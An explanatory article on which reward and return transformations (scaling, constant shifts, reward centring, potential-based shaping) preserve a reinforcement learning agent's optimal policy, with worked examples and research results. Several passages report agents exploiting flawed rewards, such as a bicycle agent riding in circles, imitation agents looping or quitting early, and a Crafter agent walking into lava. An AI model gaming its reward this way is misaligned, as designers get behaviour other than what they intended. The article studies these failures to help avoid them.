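# Which reward and return transformations preserve an agent's optimal policy

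## What does it mean for a change to the reward to preserve the optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually learns to act in ways that maximize its total reward.

Designers rarely train an agent on exactly the number they will use to judge it. They transform the reward by shrinking large rewards to keep the arithmetic stable, cutting off extreme values, adding hints that speed up learning, or giving distant rewards less weight than near ones. The learning algorithm then maximises the transformed quantity, called the trained objective, while people judge the finished agent by the untransformed total, called the score. The problem is to know when the best behaviour for the trained objective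 is also the best for the score.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that agents on Atari video games, a standard test bed, learn from clipped and discounted rewards, while researchers report total game scores without clipping or discounting. Training and evaluation also differ in newer work. In *Habitats* (2026), a framework for evolving agents' objectives, policies learn with a discount but are evaluated on the sum of undiscounted rewards over up to 1,000 steps. *ORPG* (2026), a method for training language models on several objectives at once, uses calibrated scores for usefulness and harmlessness in training and raw scores in evaluation.

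When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and some clip the term inside that penalty. Clipping can create a mismatch between the optimised objective and the intended one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates this mismatch from estimation error, because it can remain even with infinite evaluation data.

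The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a reward empirically by computing its correlation with task metrics across evaluation episodes. This check is sensible, but it covers only behaviour the agent has already produced. Whether a transformation preserves the optimal policy depends on all possible behaviour, so settling the question requires a proof or a counterexample.

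### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of starting in each state, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

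A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies that also depend on the past can do no better here, because some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. It equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

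A policy's expected return, J(π), is its value averaged over the possible starting states. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. Belomestny and colleagues use a slightly stronger definition, which requires the highest possible value from every state, but the two definitions differ only in states that the policy never reaches. Given the optimal Q-values, an agent can follow an optimal policy by picking an action with the highest Q-value in each state. If several actions tie, it may mix them in any proportion.

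Some tasks end, such as a game or a walk through a maze, while others continue indefinitely, such as controlling a chemical plant. The same notation covers both if each task that ends has a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. In a task that ends, γ can equal 1, which makes the return the sum of the rewards. In a continuing task that sum may be infinite, so researchers either set γ below 1 or maximise the average reward per step. With γ below 1, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

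A second difference is that, in a task that ends, the agent's choices can affect how many steps the run lasts, and so how many rewards there are to transform. In a continuing task, every policy collects one reward per step forever, so run length cannot favour one policy over another.

Authors disagree about whether the discount factor γ is part of the task. Skalse and colleagues include it, but Castro leaves it out of the MDP and treats optimality as relative to the agent's γ. Two agents can play the same game with different discount factors, and then it is unclear whose optimal policy is better. Castro therefore recommends that papers state both the γ used in training and the γ used in evaluation, which is normally 1 on Atari.

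### The running example

One small task is enough to test every transformation. The agent chooses among three options at the start and makes no more decisions after that.

| Option | Payments | Steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Route B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 5 | 100 |
| The Gamble | 70 or 0, with equal chance | 1 | 35 |

The score is the undiscounted total, so the Q-values at the start are simply the numbers in the last column. A policy consists of three probabilities, one for each option, and its expected return is

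J = 30·p(A) + 100·p(B) + 35·p(Gamble).

The only optimal policy is to take Route B every time. The policy ordering ranks all the other policies below it, including those that mix the options at random. Tossing a coin between Route A and Route B has an expected return of 65, which beats the Gamble. Taking Route B one time in fourteen and Route A otherwise gives 35, which ties with the Gamble. The policy ordering therefore depends on how far apart the three totals are as well as on their order.

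The options differ in ways that matter for the usual transformations. Route A gives small rewards early and often, while Route B gives one large reward late. The Gamble's reward depends on chance, and its mean is only 5 above Route A's total, so a mild distortion could reverse their ranking.

### Where a transformation can act

A designer must choose where to apply a function f. Applying it to each reward as it arrives changes the return to f(r₀) + γf(r₁) + γ²f(r₂) + …, while applying it once to the finished return gives f(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). The designer can also apply f to the learner's estimate of a Q-value, which is already an average over many possible runs.

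Squaring never changes the order of two non-negative numbers, but squaring each reward can change which option is best. Suppose one option gives a single reward of 3 and another gives a reward of 2 twice, with no discount. The second option is better, with a return of 4 against 3. Squaring each reward makes the first option better, 9 against 8. Squaring the returns instead keeps the second option ahead, 16 against 9. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping for groups of agents, states more generally that in an environment without chance, two reward functions that rank all complete runs alike have the same optimal policies.

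When returns are random, transforming them before averaging can change which option is best, even if transforming the averages would not. Suppose one option always returns 3 and another returns 5 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 2.5. The certain option is better. Squared returns average 9 for the certain option and 12.5 for the risky one, so an agent trained on squared returns picks the risky option. An agent that learns the ordinary averages and then squares them compares 9 with 6.25 and still picks the certain option.

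Even after the averaging, preserving the ranking of actions is enough only for an agent that picks the action with the largest value. Many algorithms also use the sizes of the values to decide how much probability to shift between actions. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), on training signals for single tokens in language models, gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 1 and 2, which the training signal rates 0, 1 and 4, in the same order. Shifting probability from the middle action equally to the worst and best actions gains nothing under the true values, but looks like an improvement under the training signal.

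### How much has to survive

"Preserving the optimal policy" can mean at least three things, and authors do not always say which they intend.

In the weakest sense, a change preserves the optimal policy if at least one policy is optimal both before and after it. Replacing every reward with 0 meets this condition because it makes all policies optimal, but then nothing leads the agent to the original optimum. In practice, a designer needs every policy that is optimal for the trained objective to be optimal for the score as well. For example, if three buttons give rewards of 5, 5 and 1, raising the first reward to 6 breaks a tie and does no harm, since the agent now settles on a button that was already among the best. The reverse change, from 6, 5 and 1 to 5, 5 and 1, also keeps the old optimum optimal, but the agent may settle on the second button and lose a point every time.

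A more useful condition is that the set of optimal policies stays identical, with nothing lost and nothing added. A stricter condition is that the ordering of all policies stays identical, so that for any two policies, whichever has the higher expected return before the change also has it afterwards, and ties remain ties. An identical ordering guarantees an identical optimal set, because the optimal policies are those at the top of the ordering. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the converse fails in every environment except those with a single state and only two actions, because there are always two reward functions with the same optimal policies but different orderings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a practical instance, a method for rewriting a reward so that the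 policies that were optimal at one discount factor are optimal at another. The method is guaranteed to preserve the optimal set, but the work includes an example in which the ordering changes.

The ordering of the other policies matters because learners usually do not find the optimal one. For large problems, computing it is infeasible, and training stops at a policy that is merely good. Suppose three buttons give rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and a transformation changes these to 10, 0 and 9. The optimal policy is the same, but an agent that never discovers the first button will now settle on the third and get an original reward of 0 instead of 9. Skalse and colleagues conclude that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order when the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum. If the order is identical, any policy that improves the transformed objective also improves the original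 one, wherever training stops.

Skalse and Abate also define distances between reward functions that equal zero exactly when the two policy orderings agree. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose under the true reward by moving to a policy that scores at least as high as the current one under the other reward. Matching optimal policies alone does not give such a limit, and they expect that two rewards with the same optimum can produce very different rankings of the remaining policies.

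### One environment or every environment

A guarantee can hold for one set of transition probabilities or for all of them. The difference matters because a reinforcement learning agent normally starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and the designer often does not know them either. Engineers also train robots in simulators whose physics differs slightly from that of the real world.

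Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, with a reward of 10 in x and 2 in y, while an alternative gives a certain reward of 7. The action's expected reward is 6, so the alternative is better. Changing the rewards in x and y to 6 keeps that expectation the same, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return in this environment. But if the probability of x rises to 0.9, the action's expected reward becomes 9.2 under the original rewards, and the agent should take it. With the altered rewards, the expected reward is still 6, so the agent chooses the alternative.

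Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different sets of transition probabilities, even if they differ in a single state, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies under one set but not under the other. They also prove that for any two different values of the discount factor γ, however close, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies at one value but not at the other. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state.

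Other transformations preserve the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are. A well-known one is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 theorem that this shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

If an added term F preserves the set of optimal policies for every reward function, it also preserves the ordering of all policies by expected return. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove this in *Calculus on MDPs* with a short argument. Since F works for every reward, it must work for the reward that is 0 everywhere. All policies are optimal under that reward, so they must all be optimal under F alone, which means that F gives every policy the same expected return, C. Adding F to any other reward therefore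 adds C to every policy's expected return and leaves the ordering unchanged. An added term can preserve the optimal policies but reorder the others only if it depends on the particular reward it is added to.

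## When is it safe to multiply rewards or add a constant?

Multiplying rewards by a positive constant never changes the ordering of policies. Adding a constant to every reward is safe in a task that runs forever, but it can make the best policy the worst in a task that ends.

### Multiplying by a constant

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by k. The return of any run becomes

kr₀ + γkr₁ + γ²kr₂ + … = k(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = kG.

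Multiplying every reward by k changes each policy's expected return from J(π) to kJ(π). If k is positive, the ordering of all policies therefore stays the same. This holds for any transition probabilities and discount factor. It also holds when runs end at different times, because the terminal state's reward of 0 is still 0 after multiplication.

With k = 0.1, the totals in the running example become 3 for Route A, 10 for Route B and 3.5 for the Gamble. With k = 0, all three tie. With k = −1, the totals become −30, −100 and −35, which reverses the ordering, so Route A goes from worst to best.

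Researchers rescale rewards mainly to control the size of learning steps. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, divided each update by the standard deviation of the rewards they had just collected. Without this division, the steps on a simulated humanoid would have been a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, divided rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the return. The estimate drifts during training, but the proof still applies as long as the same factor multiplies all the rewards in a run. If the factor changed partway through, early and late rewards would get different weights. The proof also assumes that the expected return is the whole objective. If the objective includes a regularising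 bonus or penalty, scaling the reward changes its weight relative to that term.

### Adding a constant when the task never ends

If the designer adds c to every reward in a continuing task, the return becomes

G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ).

The extra term is the same for every policy, so their ordering doesn't change. If the agent maximises average reward per step, every policy's average rises by c. The shift is also a special case of potential-based shaping, with potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

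Adding a constant to every reward is also safe in a finite task if every run lasts exactly T steps whatever the agent does, because every policy's return then changes by the same amount.

### Adding a constant when runs can end

A designer who adds c to "every reward" in a task that ends normally adds it only to the rewards before the end, while the terminal state goes on paying 0. A run of T steps therefore gains

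c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or cT without discounting. The addition now depends on T, which the agent can influence. In terms of shaping, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, and a potential that is the same non-zero number everywhere breaks that rule.

In the running example, without discounting, the totals become 30 + 3c for Route A, 100 + 5c for Route B and 35 + c for the Gamble.

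| Added to each reward | Route A (3 steps) | Route B (5 steps) | The Gamble (1 step) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 45 | 125 | 40 | Route B |
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 35 | Route B |
| −20 | −30 | 0 | 15 | The Gamble |
| −40 | −90 | −100 | −5 | The Gamble |

An agent choosing only between the two routes switches from Route B to Route A when c falls below −35, where both total −75. At c = −40, for example, Route A totals −90 and Route B −100. The Gamble receives the constant only once, so as c decreases it overtakes Route B sooner, at c = −16.25. For any c below −16.25, an agent with all three options takes the Gamble and scores 35 on average under the original rewards instead of 100.

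Adding a positive constant c to each reward keeps Route B on top because it is the longest option and already has the highest return, but Route A overtakes the Gamble when c exceeds 2.5. Discounting reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.9, the constant adds c to the Gamble's return, 2.71c to Route A's and 4.10c to Route B's.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove a more general version in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards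 are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a large enough constant therefore turns the first agent into the second.

### Agents that stall and agents that quit

Adding a positive constant to the reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and adding a negative one encourages it to finish early. Designers sometimes do this on purpose. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) describes a walking robot whose reward stays positive so that the agent tries to survive longer. In *Learning to Learn in Simulation* (2019), an agent loses 0.08 for each second an action takes, which encourages it to finish quickly. Such a term belongs in the reward if the designer cares about time, but it causes problems when it is added by accident.

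*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. The reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it gives the agent a hidden bonus for every extra step.

Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. From the second state, an agent could instead go back to the first once, collect the reward for the first move again, and then finish. At γ = 0.99, this detour earns a lower return than the expert's path only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. With a perfectly trained discriminator, that figure is about 63%, so the agent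 earns more by taking the detour.

The same fault appeared on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, where the agent trained with this reward completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. But the hidden bonus helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which made the reward the same at every step, and the agent still reached about a third of the expert's performance. In a continuing task, it would have learned nothing from a constant reward. Similarly, Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout, because staying alive means hitting more bricks.

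An agent that stands still may be stuck in a local optimum, even if the optimal policy hasn't changed. The standard Humanoid task gives a reward of 5 for each step without a fall, and Mania and colleagues found that their method often produced robots that stood still for 1,000 steps, collecting nearly 5,000. They judged these policies to be likely local optima, meaning that small changes made them worse although much different policies were better. They avoided the problem by removing the bonus during training and restoring it for evaluation, and their best policies averaged over 11,500. But removing the bonus also shifts the reward by a constant, and because the task can end early, the best policy without the bonus may not be the best with it.

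Another imitation method can produce the opposite fault. Its reward is log(D) − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game gives a reward of 1 for the first completion of each of 22 achievements, and adds or subtracts 0.1 when the agent gains or loses a unit of health. The trained agent ended 69% of 10,000 evaluation episodes by walking into lava, which ended the episode without a penalty. By then it had usually collected most of the achievements, and losing and later regaining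 health gave a slightly negative return because of discounting. In about 72% of cases, the agent's estimate of its future return was negative just before it entered the lava. It faced the same choice that subtracting a constant from the rewards can create, between a negative future return and a terminal state worth 0, although no constant had been subtracted here. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour and made the agent better at the two hardest achievements.

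### Repairing the shift

A constant shift preserves the optimal policy if the agent keeps receiving c after the run ends. The terminal state then gives a reward of c at every step instead of 0, so every return changes by c/(1 − γ), however long the run lasted. The designer can get the same result by adding γc/(1 − γ) to the last reward, on top of the usual c. For c = −40 and γ = 0.9, this extra term is −360. On Route A, the constant lowers the return by 108.4 over the three steps, and the extra term lowers it by another 291.6 after two steps of discounting. The total reduction is 400, the same as for the other options.

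Without discounting, the added rewards would sum to an infinite total, so the designer has to extend all runs to the same length instead. In the running example, Route A receives two more rewards of −40 and the Gamble receives four. The totals become −170 for Route A, −100 for Route B and −165 for the Gamble. Each is 200 lower than it was before the constant was added, so Route B is the best again.

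Kostrikov and colleagues used a version of this repair. They marked the terminal state explicitly and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, instead of fixing that reward at 0. The robot arm then quickly learned to imitate its human demonstrators. The researchers also tried the lump-sum formula, but it was much less stable in practice.

Another option is to remove episode endings. Burda and colleagues treated death as an ordinary move back to the start of the game, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes hiding the ends of Atari games from the agent because they leak information about the task. Adding a constant is then safe, but the task changes because the agent can now collect rewards after a failure. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) compared the two set-ups on simulated robots,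 with a penalty of 10 for each reset in the continuing version. Using the algorithm TD3, a humanoid trained to continue after resets earned a reward of 7.92 per step, compared with 5.67 for one trained on separate episodes. It also needed about 112 resets in 10,000 steps, while the other needed fewer than one on average.

### Rewards and returns are different things to shift

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) mention the positive linear transformation "familiar from utility theory" as one that preserves the optimal policy. Utility theory assigns a number to each whole outcome, so the equivalent in reinforcement learning is to replace each return G with aG + b, where a is positive. This is always safe because it changes every policy's expected return from J(π) to aJ(π) + b, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

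Replacing each reward r by ar + c gives something else:

aJ(π) + cL(π),

where L(π) is the expected number of steps under the policy, with later steps discounted. This is safe in general only if L is the same for every policy. Subtracting 40 once from each return in the running example gives −10 for Route A, 60 for Route B and −5 for the Gamble, with Route B still in front. Subtracting 40 from each reward puts Route B last.

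### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centring subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for continuing tasks and warns against using it on tasks that end. In its example grid, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it turns every reward into 0. All policies are then equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

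In a continuing task, centring can't change the optimal policy, but it can make learning much easier. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states in which one move pays 3 and the others pay 0, for an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a learner has to estimate numbers near 100 accurately enough to see differences of 1 or 2. After centring, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, with the same differences. Centring removes a common part equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which grows rapidly as γ approaches 1.

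Centring was tested with Q-learning, which learns Q-values by trial and error, on a task of accepting or rejecting jobs for a set of servers. At γ = 0.99, it reduced the typical size of the learned values from 267.91 to 0.42. Adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards gave five versions of the task with the same optimal policies. Ordinary Q-learning learned at very different speeds on the five versions, while Q-learning with centring behaved almost identically on all of them.

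The estimate of the average doesn't have to be exact, because an error of k shifts the value of every state and action by the same amount, k/(1 − γ). But the estimate must be the same for all the policies being compared. If one policy earns 5 per step and another earns 1, subtracting each policy's own average leaves both with an average of 0 and hides which is better.

Wan and colleagues repeated the test with four widely used deep learning algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, all continuing. Adding 100 to every reward reduced performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, even after they subtracted the 100 before comparing results. In several cases the agent did worse than one acting at random. Centring removed this sensitivity and also improved performance on the original rewards, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC gain comes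 almost entirely from one swimming task and averages about 7% without it.

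## Why does potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The agent received an extra reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the extra reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading back.

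Adding rewards to guide learning is called shaping, a term from experimental psychology. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) trace the term to B. F. Skinner, who taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. Like the rat, a learning agent rewarded only for pushing the lever may take a very long time to find it by accident.

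A year after the bicycle paper, Ng and colleagues showed how to add such guidance safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it, whatever the transition probabilities.

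### The additions cancel along a run

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With each addition discounted by its delay, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything in between cancels, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

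In a task that runs forever with γ below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies, including those far from optimal.

The same sum works from any state in the middle of a run. An agent in state s that takes action a has a shaped Q-value of

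Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

If two actions have Q-values of 12 and 9 in a state with potential 5, shaping changes them to 7 and 4. The first action is still better by 3.

Ng and colleagues proved this with the Bellman equation, which sets an action's optimal Q-value equal to the expected next reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution.

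The term "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path between them. Jenner and colleagues make this analogy exact by treating the shaping term as the discounted gradient of Φ.

### Why circling no longer pays

An agent starts in a far state, one move from a near state, which is one move from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 30 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without shaping, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 30 = 27, and moving back and forth between the far and near states forever has a return of 0.

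With an added bonus of 10 for every move towards the goal, as in the bicycle experiment, going straight to the goal returns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. Moving back and forth forever returns 10 + 0 + 8.1 + 0 + … ≈ 52.6, so the agent never reaches the goal.

If the potential is 10 in the near state and 0 in the other two, moving from far to near earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, or −9 after one step of discounting. These cancel, so the agent gains nothing from the loop, however often it repeats it. Going straight to the goal returns 9 + 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 27, the same as before shaping.

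Any run from the near state loses 10 in total. A loop that starts there accounts for 1.9 of this, since −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. The agent is then back in the near state with a further loss of 10 ahead of it, which two steps of discounting reduce to 8.1. The loop therefore only brings forward part of a loss that the agent can't avoid.

Shaping can also spread a delayed reward over the steps that lead to it. In the running example, without discounting, Route B gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100. If the four states between its start and end have potentials of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the start and end have 0, shaping adds 20, 20, 20, 20 and −80. Route B now gives 20 at each of its five steps, so the agent is rewarded from the first step. The total is still 100, so the comparison with Route A and the Gamble doesn't change.

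The ideal potential is each state's optimal value. The shaped optimal value of every state is then 0, and the agent can recognise a good action from its immediate reward alone. Designers don't know the optimal values in advance, but they can often estimate them. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected.

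### Other additions can mislead, but not everywhere

The 1999 paper also contains a converse. If an additive term can't be written as a difference of potentials, there is at least one combination of transition probabilities and original rewards for which adding it leads the agent to a suboptimal policy. The same term may do no harm in many other environments.

The proof starts from the all-zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, so a term F that is safe for every reward must give them all the same total. Call this total C(s) for an agent that starts in s. A move from s to s′ earns F now and C(s′) one step later, so

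C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′).

Setting Φ(s) = −C(s) and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is a potential-based term.

Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as diagonal moves on a grid. The main requirement is that if a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

A copy of the original reward is a term that is safe to add in some cases but not all. Adding it doubles every return, which can't change the best policy. In the running example, it adds 30 to Route A, 100 to Route B and 35 to the Gamble. But if the designer keeps these additions and changes the task so that Route A is worth 90 and Route B 30, the totals become 120 and 130, and the agent wrongly takes Route B. Skalse and colleagues characterise the larger set of transformations that are safe in a particular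 environment.

### Three conditions

The cancellation requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the learner. Designers sometimes leave γ out and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because it looks like the natural measure of progress. In the example with the near and far states, moving forward would then earn 10 and moving back would lose 10, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 9. Each loop earns 1, and repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 5.3. More generally, if the shaping term uses a factor g and the learner uses γ, the agent gets an extra reward of (g − γ)Φ(s′) for every state it enters.

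The potential must also be bounded, as Jenner and colleagues point out, so that γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes in a task that never ends. A potential over finitely many states is always bounded. But on an endless road, the state n steps from the start could have a potential of (1/γ)ⁿ. An agent that always walks forward then gets a shaping reward of 0 at every step, while one that stays at the start gets γ − 1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. The shaping gives the agent a reason to keep walking because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the final term never vanishes.

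The third condition matters most in practice. When a run ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total. The agent's actions help decide where and when the run ends, so this term can affect which policy is optimal. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must therefore be 0 in every state where a run can stop.

In the running example, without discounting, suppose the state at the end of Route A has a potential of 80 and all other states have 0. The reward for Route A's last step becomes 10 + 80 = 90, which brings the route's total to 110, compared with 100 for Route B. The agent therefore takes Route A, which earns 30 under the original reward. Any potential above 70 at that end state would also make the agent choose Route A.

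In an example from Grześ with discount factor γ, an agent chooses between two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first goal yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first goal, despite its zero reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move. This doesn't work, because the misleading potential can be one state earlier. If the last state before the end of Route A has a potential of 80, the agent gains 80 on arriving there, and no shaping term on the last move subtracts it. Route A again totals 110. If the term is kept and the potential at the end is 0, the last move's shaping reward is -80 and the total returns to 30.

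The rule also applies when training software cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps. The state where the run stops counts as an end state and needs a potential of 0, though it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. A designer who computes Φ from a formula such as distance to the goal can easily miss this, because the formula is non-zero almost everywhere. Adding a constant to every reward breaks the same rule when runs can end.

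### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, its benefit must come from how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for a common class of learners, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of the Q-values.

Suppose two agents use Q-learning and correct their estimates after every move. The first agent receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its initial estimate for each action in state s is higher by Φ(s). For example, suppose the first agent's estimates are all 0, and both agents move from a state with potential 20 to one with potential 40, with no other reward and no discount. The first agent receives a shaping reward of 20 but had estimated 0, so its error is 20. The second had estimated 20 and its estimate for the next state is 40, so its error is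 also 20. Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections stay equal as long as the agents have the same experiences. Their estimates in state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

The two agents also choose alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. Rules that work this way include always picking the best action, usually picking it but sometimes acting at random (ε-greedy), and the standard softmax rule, which gives better actions higher probabilities. A rule that makes probabilities proportional to the Q-values does not, because adding the same number to every Q-value changes their ratios.

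Wiewiora concluded that designers with a discrete set of states should set the initial Q-values instead of using shaping. Shaping can be more practical when states are continuous or when a neural network's initial outputs are hard to control.

The equivalence also means that a potential can preserve the optimal policy but still provide poor initial values. Wiewiora cites earlier results for agents that must find a goal in a deterministic environment. If the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially when the values are too high, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so the agent moves on to untried ones.

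Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a terrible potential as limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. That is true if training lasts long enough, but even a perfect potential can fail within a realistic training time. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Every optimal move then had a shaped reward of 0, and every other move had a negative one. The agent still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps, whether all Q-values started at 1 or at −1.

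Both failures come from comparing the shaped reward with a poorly chosen starting value. If that value is 1, every action turns out worse than the agent expected, so it has to try all of them in each state, perhaps several times. With a starting value of −1, even a poor action can turn out better than expected, so the agent may keep repeating the first one it tried. Starting at 0 gave fast but unsteady learning. The best starting value was slightly below 0, lower than the reward for an optimal move but higher than the reward for any other.

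More generally, Müller and Kudenko show that the first update raises an action's Q-value only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial value. They suggest adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states, chosen so that the shaped reward exceeds this threshold only for moves to better states. The optimal policy stays the same because terminal states keep a potential of 0. But the agent then gains or loses the whole constant at once when a run ends, so early in training it may rush to any terminal state, or avoid them all, including the goal.

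When the potential varies smoothly, discounting can make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, so the immediate reward discourages a move in the right direction. The return over the whole run is still correct, but an agent at the start of training has only the immediate rewards to learn from.

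### Potentials that change or depend on actions

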